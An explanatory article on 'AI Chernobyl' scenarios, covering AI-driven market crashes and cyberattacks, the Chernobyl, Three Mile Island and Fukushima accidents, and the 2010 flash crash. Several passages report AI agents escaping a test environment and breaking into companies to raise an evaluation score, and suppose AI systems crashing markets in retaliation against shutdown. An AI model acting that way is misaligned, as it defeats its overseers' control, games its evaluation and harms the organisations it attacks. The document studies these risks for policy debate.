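# Flash crashes and large-scale hacking as "AI Chernobyl" scenarios

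## What do people mean by an "AI Chernobyl"?

An "AI Chernobyl" is a hypothetical disaster that officials or the public blame on artificial intelligence. It is bad enough to change how they treat the technology, but society recovers from it. The name refers to the April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Researchers and company heads mostly use the term to predict that governments will regulate AI effectively only after a disaster on that scale. The two examples they give most often are a market collapse driven by AI trading and a vast AI-driven cyberattack.

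Much of this talk goes back to a story told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. In December 2025 Russell described a conversation with the head of a large AI company, whom he would not name. As Whitworth reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the executive saw the industry as an arms race that no single company could leave, because anyone who slowed down would be replaced. The executive thought only governments could stop the race and did not expect them to do so without a Chernobyl-scale disaster, so something like that was "the best we can hope for".

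Russell has told the story at least twice more. He repeated it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as NDTV reported in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In a later podcast, quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell explained that the executive was comparing the disaster with a world where governments don't intervene and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" comes later. The three accounts agree, but all are Russell's report of one anonymous executive's opinion, so they don't show how many executives think this way.

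Public statements from 2026 make the executive's view of the race easier to believe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their endorsement is in slight tension with the claim that nobody can pull out, though endorsing a slowdown together is much easier than slowing down alone.

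AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* offers a more cynical reading. It argues that executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from the harm their products do now, and points out that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played its risks down. This is a fair reason to discount speeches and open letters, but it fits the Russell story less well because the executive was talking in private and asked for regulation that would bind his own company.

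### What the disaster might look like

Russell gave Whitworth four scenarios:

- a worldwide recession, brought on by coordinated trades meant to crash the markets
- the loss of communications around the world after a wave of hacking
- a war or civil conflict that someone, or some AI system, sets off by influencing people's opinions
- a small engineered pandemic.

Russell said any of these could cause "thousands or millions of deaths", directly or through economic collapse, and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. He offered no calculation, and the range of deaths alone covers a factor of a thousand or so, so the figures are better read as indicating the kind of event he has in mind. The Economist leader *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic* gave a similarly loose definition of a "Chernobyl moment": a use of AI that leads to huge economic damage or loss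 of life, which could include a disaster that kills nobody.

The financial and communications scenarios both depend on systemic risk, the risk that one failure disables a whole system, such as payments or the power supply, rather than a single firm. If a bad trading program lost a bank a billion dollars, the loss would be a candidate for an "AI Chernobyl" only if it spread beyond the bank.

In the magazine article *Where will AI strike first?*, Thomas (2026) called a market meltdown the leading candidate for an AI Chernobyl among people who worry about AI. In this scenario, AI trading systems trained on the same data interpret an ambiguous headline the same way and sell at the same moment, and human traders see the fall and join in. Thomas treats the flash crash of 2010 as a small preview. A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that no comparable news explains and that largely reverses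 within minutes or hours. The scenario depends on the trading systems reacting alike, and Thomas gives no evidence that they would. Thomas's other candidates include a faulty software update to self-driving cars and a fake video that starts a military crisis.

The most specific forecast comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton told *The Guardian* in November 2026, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He meant that, by the end of 2027, an AI-powered attack on electricity generation would cause a massive brownout. He thought society could recover from it, and that it would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice.

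Accounts of the interview differ on how the financial system would fail. In Landymore's account, the brownout takes down the world financial system. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes two separate incidents, one that hits the grid and another that disables the financial system for a week. The difference matters quite a lot for how likely the forecast is. A brownout would take down the financial system only if it got past whatever backup power and spare sites the banks and exchanges have. Two separate incidents wouldn't require that, but someone would have to succeed twice, against different defences.

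Hinton does not regard this as the worst case. Later in November he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. The Chernobyl he predicts is a recoverable event that might come first. AI safety researchers call this a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action against it. An AI Chernobyl is a warning shot too big for governments to ignore.

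### Accidents, misuse and AI acting on its own

Russell said people could start any of his four scenarios using AI as a tool, or AI systems could start them as a "retaliatory warning" if humans tried to shut them down. In an interview with Fortune, Hinton also distinguished bad actors misusing AI, which is already happening, from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor.

Both lists leave out the plain accident, and that is an odd gap, because a flash crash is usually imagined as one. It helps to keep three cases apart:

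- In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody wanted, because of a fault or because it meets conditions its designers did not foresee. Thomas's trading programs all selling on the same headline would be an accident.
- In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it had disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to get into about 30 organisations.
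- In the last case, an AI system pursues something against its operators' wishes. People often call this "going rogue".

The last case mostly concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and permissions to act over many steps with little human direction, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

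These categories overlap. You could call the OpenAI break-in an accident of training, since nobody at the company wanted it. But the categories need different remedies. A rule that pauses trading when prices fall too fast limits the damage from an accidental sell-off. It does little about a state that uses AI to attack a power grid, and nothing to make an agent do what its operators want. When somebody says a disaster would finally bring regulation, it matters which kind they mean, because the regulation would probably be aimed at that kind.

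### Two other meanings of the comparison

Some people who mention Chernobyl mean a disaster that destroys public trust in the industry, and they don't expect good to come of it. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, makes this point with the burning of the *Hindenburg* airship in 1937. He told *The Guardian* in February 2026 that airships became "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI runs a real risk of the same.

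A widely deployed product that fails badly and visibly would be enough to cause an "AI Chernobyl", even if it were not superhuman. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* quotes Wooldridge's concern that commercial pressure pushes companies to release products before anyone fully understands their flaws. In a Royal Society lecture the same month, he described current systems as remarkable but liable to fail in surprising ways, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026).

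*The Economist* reported in March 2026 that AI executives fear a Chernobyl-style event with their technology at the centre of it. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, took the fear to be that AI would become publicly toxic. Within a few months, then, one executive was privately describing a Chernobyl as the best case while others were dreading one. These views are compatible, since an executive could want the regulation that might follow and still be terrified of what the public would do to the company.

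AI may lose public support even without a disaster, though. Fortune (2026) collected polling on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Three trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of respondents in two polls opposed a data centre in their area, a higher share than opposed a nuclear plant. No single event on the scale of the *Hindenburg* had happened. By then, the labs were "in full panic" about public dislike, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Six months earlier, another Fortune (2026) article had compared the growing backlash with the one against nuclear power in the 1980s. However, people can oppose a local data centre without rejecting AI, and 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about electricity prices, which would be a problem even if AI were safe.

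Other people bring up Chernobyl as a lesson in engineering and management. NDTV's report on Russell's talk called the accident a cautionary tale about secrecy, governance and ignored safety protocols. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Russell argues along these lines when he asks governments to set acceptable levels of risk. On this view, AI companies don't need to wait for an AI disaster, because the nuclear accidents have already happened and companies can copy the safety practices now.

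Another nuclear comparison involves weapons. In February, Fortune (2026) compared the secrecy and urgency of the US–China contest over AI to the Cold War arms race. This comparison helps explain why nobody slows down, but it doesn't help explain what would follow a disaster.

### The argument that a disaster would help

Russell's executive and Hinton made their case in a few sentences of conversation. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

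1. Governments will not regulate AI effectively without a disaster.
2. A survivable disaster will come before an irreversible one.
3. People will blame AI for it.
4. The response will reduce the larger danger.

The first premise is that a disaster is necessary. The other three are together meant to show that a disaster would work, and all three have to hold. If, for illustration, each of those three has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, then a disaster leads to the hoped-for result about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the world gets the disaster without the benefit.

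**The claim that governments will not act without a disaster** is already false if taken literally. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and three days later, without any catastrophe, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. The company could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone (Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face also fell far short of a catastrophe, but it still became an argument for a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

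The executive's prediction was about *effective* regulation, however, and the record there is much weaker. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that policymakers were becoming more open to action, but he worried that their early steps were at least a year behind the technology. On a single day at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They probably would not have done so if they thought the existing rules were enough. But the word "effective" can make the premise impossible to refute, because a believer can dismiss any rule that arrives without a disaster as ineffective. A fairer test is whether the rules before the big nuclear accidents were much weaker than those after.

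Another premise is that a survivable disaster will come first. The executive presented the smaller disaster and the irreversible one as alternatives, and gave no reason to expect the smaller one first. The OpenAI break-in is some evidence for the premise, since it shows that AI systems can misbehave seriously and visibly while people can still respond. But Russell told the podcast that there is a point after which AI will escape human control sooner than researchers can work out how to control it, and that most people he talks to think the world has already passed that point. If they are right, a warning shot could come before the irreversible disaster and still be too late, unless the response also slows development down.

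Some of Russell's own scenarios have this problem. An AI system that crashes the markets to deter humans from switching it off is already out of control. The economy might recover, but it is much less clear that humans would regain their authority.

How much damage a market crash or cyberattack can do also matters. If such events usually stay contained, they may never get big enough to count as an AI Chernobyl. If they spread easily between finance, power and communications, the disaster may be harder to survive than the term implies.

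An "AI Chernobyl" would be a disaster that people blame on AI. Chernobyl was clearly a reactor accident, but AI is often one component among many, so its role in a disaster can be harder to identify. During the US war on Iran in 2026, the American military blew up an elementary school and killed more than 160 people, dozens of them children. The Pentagon was reportedly using Claude to select targets, but the military refused to say whether AI had helped plan that strike, according to Tangermann. The public therefore could not find out whether AI was involved. flyingpenguin argues that AI disasters are already happening all the time and that talk of a future *Hindenburg* helps people ignore them.

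Cyberattacks can be easier to attribute to AI than market crashes, but sometimes only because a company chooses to disclose them, as Anthropic did with the 2025 campaign involving Claude. No such company monitors attackers who run a model on their own computers. After a market crash, investigators might not be able to separate AI's role from that of ordinary automated trading and human panic, or might do so only after people had stopped paying attention.

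The premise that the response will reduce the larger danger has the least support so far. Schneier on Security argued that the restrictions on Fable would not help because the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. It said a real solution needs collective action that "just isn't possible right now". The shutdown bill is better targeted, and Mowshowitz thought its main requirement was obviously good. But he noted that a company could easily afford the maximum fine, around $20 million a day, if its other option was to stop serving its model.

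A frightened public might also demand something unrelated. After a blackout, voters could turn against data centres, or whichever company was in the news, without demanding limits on the development of more capable models. Hinton's remark about leaders "other than Trump" is a significant concession, because the most advanced labs are in the United States and China. A disaster that persuaded every government except the American one would leave many of those labs under the same rules as before.

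## What did nuclear accidents change?

Whether the world needs an AI Chernobyl depends partly on what changed after the nuclear one. Three accidents at nuclear power plants changed how governments treat nuclear power: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Chernobyl in April 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. All three led to better safety rules. But some governments had serious rules long before the accidents, and fear of accidents also helped to stop countries from building reactors. The lack of those reactors may have caused far more deaths than the accidents did.

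### How the Chernobyl reactor exploded

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators control the pace with rods that absorb neutrons, and pushing the rods in should slow the reaction. The Soviet RBMK design at Chernobyl had two flaws that undermined this control.

One flaw was that the cooling water also absorbed neutrons. When water boiled into steam it absorbed fewer, so the power rose, which boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In normal operation other effects limited this feedback, but at low power with few control rods in the core, the power could rise uncontrollably. The other flaw was in the rods, which had graphite sections on their lower ends. When a fully withdrawn rod dropped, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the power there rose before the absorbing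 part of the rod arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and for the first few of those seconds an emergency shutdown could increase the power.

World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives the timeline of the night:

1. On 25 April, staff began shutting down Unit 4 for maintenance. They planned to test whether the turbine, as it slowed down after a power cut, could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. At 14:00 they switched off the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for more electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours and the test slipped to the night shift.
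2. At 00:28 on 26 April the power collapsed to about 30 megawatts of heat. The test needed 700 to 1,000. Either an operator made a mistake or the control system failed. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, then built up and held the reaction down.
3. The operators pulled out most of the rods to compensate. They got the power back to only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test anyway. Plant policy required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and later calculations gave eight.
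4. At 01:23:04 they started the test. The pumps slowed, less water flowed through the core, and more of it probably boiled.
5. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Soviet investigators never established why. Three seconds later the power was past 530 megawatts and climbing. Fuel ruptured, the rods jammed halfway down, and two explosions destroyed the reactor.

Soviet officials put nearly all the blame on the operators. Their August 1986 report conceded that the steam effect had made the accident worse, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but it left out the flaw in the rods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, accepted the Soviet account at the time, but its 1992 report *The Chernobyl Accident* shifted much of the blame to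 the design.

The disabled protections turned out to explain little of the accident. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling, and the IAEA's experts thought this had no effect on the explosion. Normal procedures required operators to block one of the automatic shutdowns at low power, and leaving it on might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. The operators' mistakes were running with too few rods in the core and changing the test plan on the spot. They may not have known about the shortage of rods, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a reading. They also did not know that the figure mattered for an emergency shutdown.

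Others in the industry did know about the rods. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in 1983, and the chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused it. The IAEA added that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island either. In the terms of the AI debate, these were warning shots, and the Soviet industry failed to learn from them.

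### The toll

The explosions killed two workers, and acute radiation poisoning had killed another 28 people by the end of July. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which presents the findings of more than 100 scientists, attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation as of mid-2005. It also reported about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, mostly in people who were children or teenagers in 1986. At least nine of the children had died.

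Projections of the eventual cancer deaths vary much more. Three of the figures below come from *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018). The others come from *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) and *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath* (The Ecologist).

| Projected deaths | People covered | Source |
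|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | Cardis and colleagues |
| 9,000 | About 6 million, adding residents of other contaminated areas | Cardis and colleagues |
| 16,000 | About 570 million people in Europe | Cardis and colleagues |
| 27,000 | The whole world | Gronlund |
| 40,000 | Everyone in a UN estimate of the total dose | The Ecologist |

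Greenpeace published a figure as high as 90,000, as openDemocracy reported.

The lower figures differ mostly because they cover different numbers of people. In the models, risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so including hundreds of millions of people who received very little radiation adds thousands of deaths. (The average European got about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl over 20 years, compared with about 20 millisieverts from natural sources.) If tiny doses are harmless, the larger totals are too high. The estimates also use different risks per unit of dose. The Ecologist's figure is based on a 10% chance of a fatal cancer per sievert, while the European figure of 16,000 implies about 5%. The European figure also has an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000, so it doesn't really conflict with most of the others.

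The estimate of 16,000 deaths can never be checked, because that many deaths would be about 0.01% of all cancer deaths in the population, far too few to show up in national statistics. Chernobyl became the world's standard example of a technological disaster even though most of its deaths are known only by statistical inference.

After Chernobyl, the authorities moved 116,000 people out immediately and about 350,000 in all. Estimates from the 1990s put the total cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the emergency response and decontamination alone involved more than 500,000 personnel and cost about $68 billion in 2019 dollars. Chernobyl is therefore roughly at the low end of Russell's range of deaths and costs for an AI disaster.

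Some of the harm came from the response to the accident. The WHO release described mental health as the largest public health problem it created, and attributed this partly to a lack of accurate information. Relocation was traumatic, and later relocations did little to reduce radiation exposure.

### The safety rules that followed

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation and had no clear effect on anyone's health, but it melted about half of the reactor core and frightened the industry. In December 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant, and the heads of the other utilities hear the results. This is unusually tough for a trade body, but the companies accepted it because a meltdown at the worst plant would hurt all of them. Verma and Williams (2025),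 in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, quote the industry's saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". Unplanned emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply over the following decade.

The federal regulator also wrote more rules and enforced them more strictly. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a Republican Congress targeted this stricter regulation in the 1990s. The article traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements in the years before the accident, whose members had learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

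Chernobyl led to reactor fixes within months and treaties over several years. Soviet engineers added fixed neutron absorbers to the remaining RBMKs, sped up the emergency shutdown, and put a display of the rod margin in the control room. They also introduced a two-key system so that no single person could bypass the emergency protection. On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's board decided to convene a meeting of experts, which took place in Vienna that August. In September, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The first was clearly needed because the Soviet government had waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and other countries found out when Swedish monitors picked up the radiation.

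In May 1989 the world's operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in effect an international INPO. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It commits countries to basic safety principles and to reviewing each other's reports, but it has no penalties.

None of this prevented the Fukushima accident on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami went over the plant's seawall and flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Verma and Williams point out that the height of the wall and the position of the generators were chosen before construction began. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but had not acted on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear governance that describes a habit of "strategic overlooking", in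 which officials followed formal procedures and avoided uncomfortable facts. At the time of the accident, the safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced the regulator with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and introduced stricter standards in July 2013. The country ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015.

The United States had fairly strong nuclear rules before its accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a federal licence for private reactors before anyone had built a commercial one. Congress passed a liability scheme in 1957 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. It did all this without a meltdown to prompt it, although Hiroshima had already shown how destructive nuclear fission could be. The Soviet Union had decent rules on paper, but its regulator could not enforce them, and Chernobyl's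 Unit 4 fell well short of the standards in force when it was designed. The AI executive's prediction that effective regulation needs a disaster therefore fits the Soviet Union and Japan much better than the United States.

### Did accidents stop countries building reactors?

Nuclear accidents encouraged both rules that made reactors safer and decisions not to have reactors at all. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987. In Sweden the Green Party entered parliament in 1988, and Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that it did better in areas with more fallout, even after adjusting for voters' earlier views on nuclear power. Germany had planned a phase-out since the early 2000s but extended its reactors' lives in 2010. It reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident and shut its oldest reactors, then closed the last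 three in April 2023.

About 20 reactors a year came online worldwide in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after it the average was four a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Makarin and colleagues compared the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and found a sharp drop in the growth in reactor numbers right after 1986, mostly in democracies, which each added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before.

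They also suggest an explanation, which is that rival industries made use of the public's fear. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies gave more money to American congressional candidates, and donations began to correlate with votes against nuclear power. British MPs sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to attack nuclear power in parliament, but no more likely to talk about other safety issues.

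Makarin and colleagues counted operating reactors, which take years to build. Most Western plants due to open in 1987 or 1988 would have had to be ordered in the 1970s, so much of the immediate drop probably reflects choices that utilities made before the accident. Some governments did cancel half-built plants or close working ones afterward, but that effect is smaller than the drop in the graph.

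The American evidence is similar. Utilities began ordering commercial-scale plants in 1963 (Brookings, *Three Strikes and Out?*, 2016), and 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). Writing in the mid-1980s, before Chernobyl, Lanouette described an industry already in deep trouble. Utilities had just abandoned plants in four states, and California's Diablo Canyon had taken 17 years and $5.6 billion to finish. Demand for electricity was also growing much more slowly than planners had expected. In 1974 the US government projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. In 2016, about 500 would have covered its average consumption.

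Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that Three Mile Island itself halted the growth of the American fleet. They start from the official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which looks far too optimistic given how wrong the demand forecasts were. It's also hard to separate accidents from costs, because stricter safety standards were one reason construction got more expensive. Most plausibly, the accidents deepened and prolonged a decline already under way in the United States, and mattered more in countries such as Germany and Italy, where politicians closed working plants.

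Germany offers the clearest evidence on the effects of the retreat from nuclear power, because the closures after Fukushima have an obvious date and cause. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that found that closing about half of the country's reactors led power companies to burn more fossil fuel, which noticeably worsened local air pollution and had a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

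They estimate that air pollution resulting from the slowdown after Chernobyl has taken away 318 million years of life worldwide. If each of the 16,000 projected cancer deaths in Europe takes away 20 years, the radiation's toll is 320,000 years, about a thousandth as many. The 318 million estimate attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl, which is surely wrong, and leaves out any meltdowns that the missing reactors might have had. The paper itself warns against taking it literally. But even if Chernobyl caused only a tenth of the slowdown, the loss would still be about a hundred times greater than the loss from the radiation.

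With few new plants opening, democracies also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and the same researchers found that such reactors have more incidents. An AI equivalent would be a ban on new models that left companies running older, less safe ones for years.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He built the theory around Three Mile Island in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

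At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor until a relief valve opened, and the valve then stuck open. The control room indicator showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position, so the operators believed it had shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another instrument seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

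Each of these faults was fairly minor. Perrow argued that the danger came from the system's complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions meant that parts could affect each other in ways that nobody had planned and operators could not see. Tight coupling meant that one part's failure reached the next before anyone could intervene. A system with both will sooner or later produce a combination of failures that nobody anticipated. Extra safety devices, such as the relief valve, don't necessarily help, because they add interactions. Perrow thought management couldn't solve the problem either. Operators need to improvise on the spot when interactions are complex, but they need to follow central procedures strictly when coupling is tight, and an organisation can't easily have both.

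Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems safely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which all looked dangerous by Perrow's criteria but had very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and get credit for reporting their own mistakes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, then tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in an organisation that had looked very reliable, and mostly sided with Perrow.

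Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long an inevitable accident should take to happen. It also fits the nuclear record less well than you might expect. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, specialists had already identified the dangers and managers had neglected them. Even Three Mile Island had a precursor. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. An organisation that shared and acted on bad news could probably have prevented all three accidents or made them much less severe. This is closer to the Berkeley view.

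That is only mildly encouraging for AI. High-reliability organisations build their skill by doing nearly the same thing thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI companies replace their main product every few months.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

Much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology concerns bombs, arms control and the IAEA rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Only the last group, which is fairly new, deals much with the safety of civil reactors. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it is also informative to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

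Kierans and colleagues focus on civil nuclear power, which they consider the closest parallel among the industries they studied. But they compare a meltdown to an AI takeover, which is a different kind of event from a market crash or a cyberattack. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases the parallel on scale. A 1975 report for the US regulator estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause about 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer, and Ortega argues that AI could also kill thousands of people in a short time. A similar death toll may justify similar concern, but it doesn't mean that similar rules would work.

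The AI Chernobyl argument depends more on how a disaster unfolds than on its size. A reactor accident has a visible source at a known location. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, and satellite photographs showed the wrecked reactor. Software emits no radiation, so people would notice a blackout or a market crash but might not see AI's role in it. Hatz lists AI's intangible nature among the main differences that scholars identify between AI and nuclear technology. Some of these scholars propose monitoring chips instead, since chips are physical and come from a few suppliers. But chips can't be detected by radiation either, and controlling them may not be enough once someone has copied a trained model.

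Only a few companies build frontier models, so they could inspect each other as nuclear utilities do, and they have the same reason to, because the public may blame all of them for one company's disaster. However, nuclear utilities run their own reactors, while AI companies provide their models to customers, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without its maker's knowledge. An INPO for AI companies might prevent a repeat of OpenAI's escaped agents, but it would have little control over a trading firm or a criminal gang.

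Once engineers understood the steam effect and the graphite on the rods, they could also alter every RBMK in the same way. Ortega notes that no current tool can reliably explain why an AI system produced a particular output. An investigation might establish what a model did, and retraining might stop it, without anyone knowing whether the next model had the same fault. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, since the official explanation of Chernobyl was wrong for six years even though the physics was well understood in principle.

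The strongest resemblance between Chernobyl and AI is secrecy. Soviet officials hid the accident from residents and the rod flaw from foreign experts, and they had also hidden the Leningrad accident from Chernobyl's operators. Private companies own much of the relevant information about AI, and Kierans and colleagues complain that outsiders can see little of how those companies test their systems or manage risk. Armed forces are no more open. The Pentagon, for example, stayed silent about the school bombing in Iran.

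Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which gave other governments a direct interest in the safety of Soviet reactors. About 70% of it landed in Belarus, but radioactive rain also fell on Scandinavia, the Alps and the Welsh mountains. A market crash or a computer worm would cross borders faster, so governments would again want early notification, but they would be much less willing to provide it. Unlike a reactor leak, which benefits no country, hacking is something many governments do themselves, and reporting an AI-driven attack promptly and in full might reveal what their own agencies can do.

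## How does a flash crash happen?

Financial markets share the two features that Perrow blamed for the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island: they are "interactively complex and tightly coupled", as a Nautilus article about the flash crash of 6 May 2010 put it. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, was down about 1,000 points at its lowest and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. People still disagree about the cause, even though regulators could look up every trade.

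On an electronic exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price. The order book is the list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest if that wasn't big enough, and so on. A market is liquid when the book holds so many offers that even a large sale barely moves the price.

Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that buy and sell all day and earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. They try to hold very little of what they trade, because a fall in price would cost them money. In many markets they have no duty to keep trading when prices become volatile, so a market can look very liquid until somebody urgently needs to sell.

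### 6 May 2010

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. The two American market regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, published a joint report in September 2010, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length. In New York time, the sequence was roughly this:

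1. At 2:32 p.m. prices were already unusually volatile and order books were thinning. A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure from futures to the stock market.
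3. The high-frequency traders soon held as much as they wanted and started passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.
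5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price of the E-mini steadied and soon began to rise.
6. Many individual shares kept falling, because their own market makers had pulled back. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, ran into nearly empty order books. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.
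7. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most shares had recovered too.

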